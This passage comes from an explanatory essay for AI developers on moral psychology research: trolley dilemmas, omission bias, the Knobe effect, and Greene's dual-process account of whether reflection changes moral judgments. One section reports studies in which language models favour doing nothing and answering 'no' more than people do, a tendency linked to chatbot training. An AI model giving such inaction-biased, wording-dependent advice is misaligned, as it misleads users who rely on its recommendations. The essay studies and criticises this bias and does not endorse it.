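Even the 0.34 is larger than the 0.25 from the stories about Ned and Oscar, although neither comparison involves personal force. People may also be responding to other differences between a trapdoor in a bridge and a side track. No single number measures how much the means/side-effect distinction matters across all stories.

### When force and means combine

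Bago and colleagues tested the interaction with four stories. In the switch case, the agent uses no personal force and the death is a side effect. In the loop case, which is like Ned's, the agent still uses no personal force, but the death is a means. In the collision case, the agent must run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and knocks someone off on the way, so the agent uses personal force but the death is a side effect. In the ordinary footbridge case, the agent uses personal force and the death is a means.

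If *R* is the average rating of a story, the interaction is

(*R*footbridge − *R*collision) − (*R*loop − *R*switch)

Both brackets give the effect on approval of making the death a means, the first when the agent uses force and the second when the agent doesn't. If the effects of the two features were additive, the result would be zero. A negative result indicates that making the death a means lowers approval more when the agent also uses force.

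In the Western cluster, the trolley-story result was −1.23 points on the nine-point scale, with overwhelming evidence for an interaction. In the Southern cluster it was −1.00, but the Bayes factor of 9.4 fell just short of the threshold. In the Eastern cluster it was 0.11, with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 0.6.

When Bago and colleagues included people who already knew the dilemmas, the interaction grew to −1.39 in the Southern cluster, where the evidence became very strong, and to −0.85 in the Eastern cluster, where the evidence stayed inconclusive. It hardly changed in the Western cluster. They had expected the interaction to weaken. Familiarity may change how people reason about these cases, or people who know them may differ in some other respect, such as education, but the study can't separate these explanations. With no exclusions at all, even the Eastern cluster showed strong evidence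 of an interaction in the trolley stories.

The interaction was weaker for the speedboat stories in the West (−0.64), and the results in the East and South were inconclusive regardless of which participants the researchers excluded. Everyone read the speedboat story second, so fatigue or the first story may have affected their answers.

The study had too few usable participants in the East to show that the interaction is absent there. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 1,800 in each cluster. For the trolley stories, they had 2,971 in the West but only 690 in the South and 323 in the East. Designers can rely on the interaction for Western users but should treat its strength elsewhere as unknown.

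Bago and colleagues also predicted that the interaction would be stronger in collectivist cultures, where people tend to put the group before the individual. They reasoned that guilt and shame contribute to the aversion to personal force, and that people in such cultures report these emotions more often. They tested this prediction with a collectivism score for each country and four questionnaire scores for each person. Every preregistered result was inconclusive. For country scores, the Bayes factors were 1.2 for the trolley stories and 0.9 for the speedboat stories.

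In an unplanned analysis that kept all participants, two tests gave moderate support for the prediction. One used country scores and the speedboat stories, and the other used a personal score and the trolley stories. Each matching test with the other story was inconclusive. A developer has no good reason to adjust a system's treatment of personal force according to how collectivist a user's country is.

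The researchers describe the personal force effect as culturally universal, but add that this applies only to the cultures they tested. Their participants averaged about 26 years old and were mostly educated and all online. None came from small hunter-gatherer societies.

### Acts and omissions

A classic comparison of harmful acts and harmful omissions comes from a 1991 study by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron. A tennis player has dinner with a rival the night before their match and knows that the rival is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In the other, the rival chooses it himself and the player says nothing. The player wants the rival to fall ill in both versions, yet many people judge him more harshly when he recommends the dressing. Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated the experiment in *Action-inaction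 asymmetries in moral scenarios* and again found that people judged the harmful act more harshly.

People tend to judge harm caused by an action as worse than the same harm caused by inaction. Psychologists call this omission bias, though the word "bias" implies that the judgment is a mistake, which some philosophers deny. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in a preregistered meta-analysis. The average effect was *g* = 0.45 (*g* is Cohen's *d* adjusted for small samples). The confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the average effect could be very small or fairly large. Some, but not all, of their tests suggested that publication bias had inflated the average.

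The asymmetry between harmful actions and harmful omissions was stronger when people judged wrongness or blame than when they made decisions. Someone can think a doctor who gives a fatal injection is worse than one who withholds a life-saving drug, and still choose to vaccinate their own child when the vaccine is less dangerous than the disease. The evidence is therefore stronger for an AI system that uses the asymmetry to predict blame than for one that uses it to predict that people will choose inaction.

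### Good and bad side effects

The fourth finding is about how people decide whether someone did something intentionally. In a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. A second story is identical except that the programme helps the environment.

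The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, but people are more likely to call the harm intentional than the help. In Knobe's 2003 study of 78 people, 82% thought the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% thought he helped it intentionally. Klein and colleagues repeated the test with 7,982 people, who rated how intentional the side effect was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help. The effect size (*d*) was 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original study, and about 95% of the individual samples showed a significant effect. People also blamed the chairman for the harm (6.03) far more than they praised him for the help (2.54).

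Knobe thinks moral judgment is part of how people use the concept of intentional action. Other philosophers, including Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, suggest that people know the harm was not strictly intended but won't say so because it would sound like an excuse. The replication supports the pattern but does not show which explanation is right.

Either way, the effect is a problem for an obvious software design, in which one component works out the facts of a case, including what the person intended, and then passes them to a separate component for moral evaluation. In ordinary speech, whether something counts as intentional depends partly on whether it was bad, so this design would wrongly predict that people describe the two chairmen in the same way.

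### Omission bias in language models

Language models have reproduced some of these patterns for years. *A moral Turing test* reports that two models from the GPT-3.5 generation, like people, accepted a sacrifice more readily in impersonal stories, such as the switch case, than in personal ones, such as the footbridge case. Models tested later distinguished between actions and omissions more strongly than people do.

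Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 people from a representative US sample in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. The dilemmas included realistic choices about medically assisted suicide, whistleblowing and saving water in a drought. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) endorsed doing nothing more often than people did in the moral dilemmas, whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

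The models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question to swap the meanings of "yes" and "no" could reverse a model's recommendation. Cheung and colleagues checked both tendencies with 474 more people and reworded dilemmas, and then with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Both persisted in the models, while people's answers were much more stable.

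A further experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the model before any chatbot training, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot showed strong omission and "no" biases, which counts against the idea that the model simply absorbed them from human writing. Maier suggests that developers introduced the biases by training the model on what the company and its users considered good chatbot behaviour. Raters may well prefer a cautious answer from a chatbot even when they would act differently themselves, and a model that learns from their ratings will learn that caution.

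*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger test with 218 pairs of stories. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's decision, and the question is whether to tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias, because the deer's fate then depends on what was going to happen anyway.

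The rate of double "no" answers across eight models ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. In all three model families where sizes could be compared, the larger model had the lower rate, with Llama 3.1 falling from 49% to 11%. Most of these models are well behind the best of late 2026. Gemini's low rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of the pairs, and double "yes" answers make the deer's fate depend on the starting situation just as much as double "no" answers do.

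Two features of the test limit what these rates mean. Lee and colleagues began with 657 usable pairs and had another model answer them in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher. They kept only pairs on which at least two of these simulated philosophers consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models answered "no" both times on 30% of the selected pairs, but on only 17% of a random sample from the full set, so these rates apply to unusually contested cases. The more serious problem is that "no" always means inaction. A model that tends to answer "no" whatever the question, as Cheung and colleagues found that many do, would get a high score for omission bias without having any bias towards inaction.

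Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. Telling a model to reason step by step lowered the rate, as did having it state a general moral principle before seeing the question. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best argument against it raised the rate, as did asking the model to imagine the reversed situation. Perhaps a model that has first answered in favour of inaction then produces arguments to justify that answer. The prompts that helped also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

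Small changes in wording can affect results like these. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' moral answers changed when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that earlier conclusions about how closely models match human judgments do not hold. A developer testing for omission bias should vary the labels and include questions in which "yes" means doing nothing.

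### Whether a system should copy these patterns

A system that predicts how people will react to an action needs to consider all four features. Whether it should also treat them as morally important is an ethical question, and the answer may differ for each feature.

Greene argues that personal force is morally irrelevant. If asked directly, hardly anyone would say that killing a man by pushing him with a pole is worse than killing him with a trapdoor just because the push takes muscular force. Peter Singer suggests in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that people react to personal force anyway because, for most of human history, people could only kill each other at close range, so they could evolve an aversion to that kind of violence but not to killing by flipping a switch. If Greene and Singer are right, the designers of a rescue robot may have to allow for the public's dislike of shoving,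 even though there is no moral reason for the robot to use the trapdoor instead.

One reply is that people who recoil from using force on others are safer to live with, even if force makes no moral difference in a particular case. That is a good reason to value the reaction in humans. This reasoning is harder to apply to a software agent, which has no body with which to use force, and the trolley experiments described above tested only judgments about human agents.

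The means/side-effect distinction has a better defence. Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences*, argued that someone who harms people as a means treats them as material for a purpose, while someone who harms people as a side effect would do just as well if those people were absent. This argument doesn't depend on how many people share the intuition.

Greene's results still challenge the doctrine. If people object to using someone as a means mainly when personal force is involved, the intuition that seems to support the doctrine may partly be a reaction to force. But the objection does not disappear without force, since people still judged Ned more harshly than Oscar. In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) challenged the doctrine on different grounds, using a case much like Ned's. She argued that it seems absurd that a few extra metres of track behind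 the one person could make it wrong to turn the trolley. Public opinion cannot settle this argument, because participants in the replication were almost evenly split, with 53% judging Ned's action permissible.

A developer who accepts Quinn's argument could build it directly into a system. A planning program can remove the affected person from its model of the situation and check whether the plan still succeeds. If the plan fails, it was using that person. This procedure doesn't require survey data, although surveys would help predict who will object to the result.

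When deciding how an AI system should treat omissions, a developer needs to separate the system's own conduct from its advice. Anthropic's constitution includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as never helping with a biological weapons attack. These prohibitions restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to prevent such attacks by any available means. Claude can therefore always obey every prohibition at once by refusing to act, which is a practical advantage even if people have no omission bias.

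The moral distinction between acting and not acting doesn't carry over to advice. Lee and colleagues describe a model that recommends going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled, but not arranging the same operation if it isn't, even though the patient's condition and the risks are identical. A person may reasonably think that killing is worse than letting die, but that view doesn't justify basing advice about surgery on whether it is already scheduled. Developers should test for this kind of reversal and remove it.

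The constitution's rule about direct and facilitated harm needs separate evidence, because none of the four pairs isolates the effect of another person's free choice. Both locksmiths in the constitution's example act, but one contributes to a burglary that someone else freely chooses to commit.

An AI system can often describe a side effect without saying whether it was intentional. In the chairman case, it could report that he knew about the harm, did not want it for its own sake and went ahead anyway. Readers can then decide whether to call the harm intentional, and they won't mistake a moral judgment for a finding about the chairman's state of mind.

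The evidence is strong enough to conclude that a system that predicts human moral judgment must represent features of an action other than its outcome. It does not show that the system should give those features the same weight in its own decisions as people do in their judgments.

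## Whether reflection produces different moral judgments from intuition

Developers who pay people to rate an AI system's answers have to decide how long the raters should think before judging. If reflection shifts moral judgments in a predictable direction, hurried and careful raters will train different systems. Some alignment proposals also depend on reflection making a difference. Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and could think faster, instead of what they say they want today.

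Joshua Greene claims in his dual-process account of moral judgment that reflection moves people towards cost-benefit responses. A developer who accepts this would expect patient raters to approve more often than hurried raters of sacrificing one person to save several. The developer might also consider the patient raters' answers a better training signal because they come from reasoning rather than gut reaction. Experiments can test whether reflection makes people favour cost-benefit responses, but whether the resulting judgments deserve more trust is partly an ethical question, so a developer could accept one claim and reject the other.

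### How the dual-process account works

Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick emotional reactions, such as the horror most people would feel on seeing children set fire to a dog. They take no effort, but they are inflexible. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slower and takes more effort but can deal with almost any problem.

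In the footbridge case, the account runs as follows:

1. The thought of pushing someone triggers a strong negative feeling. People don't choose this feeling, and often can't say what set it off.
2. Conscious reasoning compares one death with five and favours pushing.
3. The two compete. In most people the feeling wins and they reject the push. Those who approve have overridden the feeling, which takes effort.

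In the switch case the feeling is weak or absent, so the cost-benefit reasoning meets little resistance and most people approve.

This account predicts that people will take longer to approve than to refuse in cases like the footbridge. Time pressure should reduce approval, because it cuts people off before they can override the feeling. A mental load, such as remembering a string of digits, should also reduce approval, because it occupies the capacity they need for reasoning. Telling people to think carefully should increase approval.

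Other psychologists expect something different. Jonathan Haidt thinks intuition settles most moral judgments and reasoning mostly supplies justifications afterwards. If so, extra time should change little. Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron think both responses come to mind at the start, and which one people choose depends on the person and the dilemma.

### The early evidence from response times

In 2001, Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains and timed their answers as they judged a large set of dilemmas. They called a dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and the injury would not come from deflecting an existing threat. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to approve of the harm than to disapprove of it, as the account predicts.

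McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that the difference between approving and disapproving was an artefact. Several of the personal dilemmas had no good reason for the harm, and people rejected them quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. Suppose, for example, that 100 people judge ten dilemmas. In five, half the people approve, and every answer takes 6 seconds. In the other five, everybody disapproves in 4 seconds. The average approval takes 6 seconds and the average disapproval about 4.7, although approving is no slower than disapproving in any single dilemma. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, the difference disappeared.

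Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, called this "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and agreed that the 2001 response times gave his account no support, but he thought better evidence had replaced them. Another researcher, Liane Young, had already told him about the problem, partly prompting him and his colleagues to run a new experiment, published in 2008. It used only dilemmas that had a clear cost-benefit rationale and divided opinion. Participants judged some of them while searching for digits. The extra task slowed their cost-benefit responses by about three-quarters of a second but did not slow their rule-based ones.

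The 2008 result is weaker support than it appears. The experiment had only 82 participants. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues point out in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) that the load did not change what participants decided, so a developer who recorded only their answers, not their response times, would have seen no effect. When Florian Cova's replication project repeated the study with 85 people, the result went against the original. Greene now lists the replication among the evidence that cost-benefit responses are not slower.

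Response times are also hard to interpret. Baron and colleagues found that people take longer to give whichever answer is rarer. This would explain why approval of the push is slow in the footbridge case, where few people approve. When a dilemma splits people evenly, the two answers take about the same time. Greene's 2008 data contain a similar pattern. When they had no digits to search for, participants who often gave cost-benefit responses gave them faster than rule-based ones, while participants who seldom gave them were slower. Greene suggested that the account might need an extra process to explain this. A simpler explanation is that people respond quickly when an answer comes easily to them, whichever answer it is.

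Greene also cited studies linking cost-benefit responses to a person's thinking style or mental capacity, including one that measured the working memory of 113 people. But Tinghög and colleagues say that study found no general effect of working memory on moral judgment.

### What the experiments show together

Response times can only hint at how people reach a judgment. A more direct test is to make people reflect more or less and see whether their answers change. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, combined the experiments that had done this with sacrificial dilemmas. Researchers had used four methods:

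- **Cognitive load:** participants do a demanding task, such as remembering a pattern of dots, while they judge.
- **Ego depletion:** researchers tire or stress participants beforehand, for example by keeping them awake.
- **Induction:** researchers tell participants to think carefully or to trust their gut, or give them a puzzle that puts them in a reflective frame of mind.
- **Time restriction:** participants must answer before a deadline, or may not answer until some time has passed.

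Rehren kept studies that asked what was right or acceptable and left out studies of what people would do. The final set had 44 articles reporting 68 studies with 14,003 participants. A positive *g* means that reflection moved people towards cost-benefit responses.

| Studies or correction | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
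| Personal dilemmas that divide opinion | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Corrected by trim-and-fill | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.05 |
| Corrected by PET-PEESE | −0.11 | −0.20 to −0.02 |
| Student samples | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| European samples | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
| Studies that confirmed their method worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Studies that combined several methods | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.00 |

The overall effect just misses statistical significance (*p* = .057), but its size matters more than whether it is significant. If half of a hurried group approved of a sacrifice, an effect of 0.06 would mean that about 52% of a reflective group approved. Even at the top of the confidence interval, 0.12, the figure would be only about 55%. Greene has argued that researchers should test the account with personal dilemmas that divide opinion, but the effect is no larger in those dilemmas. The effect was 0.11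 in a smaller analysis that scored cost-benefit and rule-based tendencies separately, and it was also not significant.

Publication bias has probably inflated even these figures. Almost no small published studies had results against Greene's account. Trim-and-fill, a correction that adds estimates for studies that seem to be missing, added 17 and lowered the average to −0.02. Another correction, PET-PEESE, made the average clearly negative, which would mean that reflection reduces cost-benefit responses. Rehren doubts this because PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect. The peer-reviewed studies averaged 0.08, while the few from theses and similar sources averaged −0.05.

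### Students and Europeans

Reflection did seem to have some effect among students and in European samples. Nobody had predicted either result, and the groups overlap, since many of the European studies used students. Rehren examined about twenty subgroups, so one or two would probably look significant by chance even if reflection had no effect. Five looked significant, which is more than chance would usually produce, but the subgroup averages include the published studies that probably exaggerate the effect.

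An effect of 0.15 would still move approval only from 50% to about 56%. People tested in university laboratories are also the wrong group for most developers, who recruit raters online far more often. Rehren found no significant effect among online workers.

Effects in opposite directions may cancel out in the average. About 81% of the variation in the results came from real differences between effects measured within the same study, for example when its participants judged several dilemmas. Reflection might therefore affect judgments about particular dilemmas without pushing people towards cost-benefit responses in general. The dual-process account predicts the largest effect in personal dilemmas, but Rehren found almost nothing there, so a developer would have to find out which dilemmas are affected without relying on that account.

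### Why small studies gave conflicting answers

The average sample had about 194 people, or 97 in each of two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the usual threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 97 people in a group, the smallest effect that researchers can reliably detect is a *d* of about 0.40. To detect a *d* of 0.06 they would need more than 4,300 people per group, and no study in the analysis had even 3,000 participants in total.

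Small samples explain much of the disagreement in the field. If the true effect is 0.06, any significant result in that direction from a study with 97 people per group will be more than four times the true effect. Early experiments that seemed to show a strong effect of time pressure were even smaller. Two by Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig, for instance, had 67 and 80 participants.

A small study that finds no effect is also weak evidence. The evidence against a large effect therefore comes from the pooled estimate, whose confidence interval excludes effects above 0.12, and from a few experiments large enough to be informative on their own.

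### A large test in three countries

Tinghög and colleagues ran a time-pressure experiment with 1,102 participants in Sweden, Austria and the United States, enough to detect an effect of *d* = 0.17. Half had to judge each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and the others had to wait 35 seconds before answering. Averaged over the dilemmas, 48.6% of the hurried answers and 45.3% of the delayed ones were cost-benefit responses. This small difference was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction and was not statistically significant.

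The results differed by dilemma. In the footbridge case, 25% of hurried participants approved of the push, compared with 15% of those who had to wait. Hurried participants also approved more often in the switch case (66% versus 59%). They were slightly less likely to approve of throwing an injured person out of an overloaded lifeboat (46% versus 51%).

Time pressure may simply have made people misread the stories. If some of them answered at random, approval would move towards 50%, and in the footbridge case it did. But in the switch case it moved away from 50%, so random answers can't explain the whole pattern. The 35-second deadline may also have left fast readers some time to reflect. The researchers tested whether deadlines make people rely more on intuition, using a puzzle in which participants choose a bowl and try to draw a winning jellybean from it. Hurried participants were more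 likely to pick the bowl with more winning beans but worse odds. But the deadline for that puzzle was seven seconds, so the result shows little about a deadline of 35.

A second experiment, with 311 Swedish students, tested the effect of mental load. Cost-benefit responses made up 46.0% of answers under load and 50.7% without it. The difference was in the direction Greene predicted but again was not statistically significant. Only one of the dilemmas, about diverting poisonous fumes in a hospital, showed a clear effect.

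Participants in both experiments also chose several times between keeping a small sum of money and giving it to charity. They gave it away in 44.1% of choices under time pressure and 46.3% after a delay. Neither time pressure nor mental load made a significant difference. These choices matter because most evidence about reflection comes from stories about killing, which few users will ask a chatbot about.

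### Whether the methods were too weak

A defender of the dual-process account can reply that the experiments didn't change how people think. Someone told to reflect may settle on an answer at once and then wait for the delay to end. Rehren's results partly support this objection, since studies where a check showed that the method had worked had an average effect of 0.11. But they did not differ significantly from the other studies, and the studies that combined several methods, which should have changed people's thinking the most, had an average effect of −0.09.

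Rehren adds that if the methods don't work, the experiments are uninformative, and nobody can cite the successful ones as evidence for Greene's account. Similarly, anyone who dismisses the studies because many were small and few were preregistered can't cite the successful ones as evidence either.

The objection matters less for a developer, because developers have the same methods as psychologists. A company can tell its raters to think carefully or make them wait half a minute before submitting an answer. If these methods fail to make people reflect in the laboratory, they will probably fail on a rating platform. The experiments don't rule out an effect of longer reflection, such as reading about an issue for a week and arguing with people who disagree. They also don't test what happens when people learn new facts, which is half of what Yudkowsky had in mind.

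### Answers before and after reflection

Comparing two groups can't show whether any individual changed their mind, so Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) asked the same people to judge the same moral dilemmas twice. Participants first answered under time pressure while remembering a pattern of dots, then saw the dilemma again and could take as long as they liked. Most of those who ended with a cost-benefit response had already given it the first time, when they had little chance to deliberate.

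Some people may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent. That might explain why so few changed their minds, but not why so many first answers were cost-benefit responses.

Bago and De Neys concluded that people have cost-benefit intuitions as well as rule-based ones. In their hybrid model, the stronger intuition determines the first answer. Reflection is more likely to overturn that answer when the two intuitions are close in strength, and it can move people toward either the cost-benefit or the rule-based answer.

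Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, tested the model with 102 Chinese students and analysed the answers of the 97 who did the memory task properly. In one version of each dilemma, participants chose whether to sacrifice one person to save five. In the other, a friend was about to make the sacrifice and participants chose whether to stop the friend. Overall, mental load had no significant effect. But when participants had to act themselves, those with the harder memory task chose the sacrifice *more* often (71%) than the others did (57%). When they only had to let the friend act, 70% of those with the harder task and 75% of the others chose the sacrifice, which is not a significant difference.

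In a second study, with 98 students, saving the larger group meant sacrificing a member of the participant's family, alone or with others. Cognitive load again raised the rate of choosing to save the larger group, from 34% to 50%. The increase occurred when the participant played a railway employee or hospital guard, but not a military commander or expedition leader.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people with time to think dwell on their responsibility for the harm and become less willing to cause it. If so, reflection sometimes strengthens the rule-based response. But their groups had fewer than 50 people each, too few to reliably detect an effect much smaller than a *d* of 0.57. They also asked people what they would do, a question Rehren excluded because it differs from asking what is right.

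The hybrid model is harder to refute than Greene's original account because it allows cognitive load to increase cost-benefit responses, reduce them or have no effect. It makes a definite prediction only if researchers know beforehand how strong each intuition is. Zheng and colleagues estimated this from approval rates in earlier studies, which is a reasonable but rough first step.

### What Greene gave up and what he kept

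In 2023, Greene gave up the idea that the rule-based response comes to mind first, accepting that both responses come quickly and neither is reliably faster. He still thinks distinct processes produce them, partly because injuries to different parts of the brain shift people's judgments in opposite directions.

His revised account borrows a distinction from the study of learning, which Fiery Cushman applied to moral judgment in 2013. People can evaluate an action in two ways. *Model-free* evaluation looks up a value that past experience has attached to the action itself. A simple rule for learning such a value is

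*Q*(*a*) ← *Q*(*a*) + α[*r* − *Q*(*a*)]

where *Q*(*a*) is the stored value of action *a*, *r* is how well or badly it turned out this time, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the value changes. Suppose a child shoves other children and gets a scolding worth −10 each time. With α at 0.5, the value of shoving goes from 0 to −5, then −7.5, then −8.75. Eventually the idea of shoving anybody feels bad, whatever the shove would achieve.

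*Model-based* evaluation works out what the action would lead to:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) *U*(*o*)

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and *U*(*o*) is the value of that outcome. If each death counts as −1, pushing the stranger scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so the model-based method ranks pushing higher. The model-free method gives pushing a low value because shoving people has led to bad results in the past. Few people have been punished for operating a trapdoor, which could explain why people object less when a switch drops the stranger onto the track.

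This version explains why people respond to the physical manner of a harm, and it allows emotion to play a part in cost-benefit judgment, since outcomes need values too. It also fits the results on time pressure, because looking up a stored value and comparing five deaths with one are both easy. Bammel (2024), in *Greene’s dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, objects that Greene still assumes the brain has two separate modules. If the brain works as one changing network, moral judgments may differ in degree without dividing cleanly into two kinds.

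Greene defends the account by dropping its claim that one process is faster than the other, which is the claim a developer would have used. If neither process is faster, there is no reason to expect an extra minute of thought to favour one of them.

Patil and colleagues (2021) found that people who give more cost-benefit responses also tend to reason better on problems unrelated to morality. Even if that is right, it doesn't follow that any given person will change their answer after thinking longer. A company might well collect more cost-benefit responses by choosing raters who score high on a reasoning test, but probably not by giving all its raters more time.

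### Whether cost-benefit judgments deserve more trust

Greene also wants to show that cost-benefit judgments are more trustworthy, at least for certain problems. If he succeeded, developers would have a reason to give these judgments extra weight, regardless of how people arrive at them. Bammel distinguishes between a direct and an indirect argument for Greene's conclusion.

The direct route starts from the experiments on personal force. In the 2009 study, 31% of participants approved of pushing the stranger by hand and 33% approved of using a pole. When a switch opened a trapdoor instead, approval was 59% if the switch was on the bridge and 63% if it was elsewhere. Greene adds the moral premise that muscular force makes no difference to whether such an act is acceptable. It follows that people's judgments are influenced by something irrelevant and are to some extent unreliable.

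The philosopher Selim Berker argues in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that such arguments either make a bad inference, for instance that a judgment must be mistaken because it comes from emotion, or depend on a moral intuition about which factors are relevant. In the second case, he says, the intuition supports the conclusion without any help from the neuroscience.

In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, which he described as work in progress, Greene (2010) agrees that no moral conclusion follows from scientific facts alone, but argues that such facts can still matter. His example is juries in death-penalty cases. Research shows that the defendant's race affects their decisions. To conclude that the decisions are unfair, we need the further premise that race ought to be irrelevant. Nearly everyone already accepts that premise,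 but without the research we wouldn't know that juries were violating it.

Greene is right about the juries, and the experiments on personal force can be used in an argument in the same way. But the example also supports Berker. We can see that the jurors' bias is unfair without knowing whether they think quickly or slowly, or which parts of their brains are active. Likewise, the discovery that people respond to personal force would have the same moral significance even if all moral judgments came from a single process.

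Greene also needs the dual-process account to show that rule-based judgments are the ones at fault. He argues that people who give cost-benefit responses know they are basing them on the number of lives at stake. That number is the same whether the agent uses a pole or a switch, so it can't explain why people treat the two differently.

That means cost-benefit reasoning avoids one mistake, but it could still make others. A method that counts only deaths ignores anything else that matters, such as whether someone has consented to a risk. Greene admits that this part of his argument leaves open the possibility that cost-benefit thinking is completely wrong and that people's intuitions are an imperfect version of the correct rules, so he also needs the indirect route.

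### The argument from unfamiliar problems

The indirect route relies on what Greene calls the No Cognitive Miracles Principle. In a passage that the blog Ethical Psychology (2015) reprints, he argues that only a miracle of this kind could make our gut reactions a dependable guide to unfamiliar problems. A problem is unfamiliar if trial and error has not prepared us for it, through our own lives, our culture or our evolution. His argument has three steps:

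1. When a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should rely less on automatic reactions and more on conscious reasoning.
2. Rule-based judgments come mainly from automatic reactions, and cost-benefit judgments come mainly from reasoning.
3. So when a moral problem is unfamiliar, we should trust cost-benefit judgments more.

Greene's examples of unfamiliar moral problems include climate change, which nobody has solved before, and poverty in distant countries. For most of human history nobody could save a stranger on another continent, so we would expect a child drowning in front of us to move us more than a famine far away. The example is persuasive, and the principle doesn't depend on any particular theory of ethics, because a reaction that experience has never corrected is unlikely to be a reliable guide to a good solution, whatever counts as good.

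Unfamiliar problems are much harder to identify. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, questions whether moral problems can be sorted by familiarity. People have a lot of experience with violence against innocent people, and with others who claim that it serves a greater good, yet Greene considers the footbridge case unfamiliar because real life almost never makes such violence the only way to save several others. According to Bammel, Greene treats almost any question as unfamiliar if people's intuitions about it conflict. On that definition, every serious moral controversy would be a reason to favour cost-benefit judgment.

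Intuition may also work better in new cases than the camera comparison suggests. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose view Greene (2017) summarises and disputes, argues that intuitions can be flexible and draw on a lifetime of experience. A quick reaction that follows a sound general principle can be right about something new. For example, people's expectations about moving objects are often correct for cartoons, which our ancestors never saw.

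Unfamiliar problems are hard for cost-benefit reasoning too. Model-based evaluation requires the probability of each outcome, which we learn mainly from experience. The trolley stories avoid this by stipulating that the stranger's body will stop the trolley. In a real emergency nobody would know that, and a rule against pushing people off bridges might save more lives than individual calculations made in a panic. Greene himself says that manual mode, his term for deliberate reasoning, can be dangerous and that automatic reactions give the right answer most of the time.

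The experiments weaken the second step most. If people still give cost-benefit responses under time pressure and while remembering patterns of dots, those responses may be as automatic as the rule-based ones, at least when the comparison is as simple as five lives against one. Greene replies that cost-benefit responses are still more rational, because people understand the costs and benefits behind them. But people can state a reason for a judgment even when that reason isn't sufficient to justify it.

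Kahane (2012), in *On the Wrong Track*, rejects the second step for a different reason. He thinks Greene mistakes ordinary deliberation for utilitarian reasoning. When people hesitate over the footbridge case, they are weighing one moral consideration against another, whereas a utilitarian would only add up the good and harm. On his view, the counterintuitive answer takes more effort, and that answer is sometimes the rule-based one. For example, most people would readily tell a small lie to spare a friend's feelings, so someone who concludes that even this lie is wrong has probably reasoned against their first reaction.

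One article in Rehren's meta-analysis is consistent with this. McPhetres and colleagues (2018) reported that reflection contributes to rule-based responses among religious people. If reflection mostly helps people apply the principles they already hold, it will lead a utilitarian and a devout believer toward different judgments, and its average effect across a mixed group of raters could easily be close to zero.

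A developer can accept the first step of Greene's argument without the rest. Advanced AI will raise moral problems that nobody has faced before, and it makes sense to reason about them carefully instead of trusting a first reaction. But careful reasoning may support a moral rule as well as a cost-benefit calculation, so this first step gives no reason to count a rater's cost-benefit responses more heavily than the other answers.

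### How long raters should think

Raters still need enough time to understand the question. Careless and confused answers weakened one of the effects in the 45-country study by Bago and colleagues, and rushing raters through long items could do similar damage.

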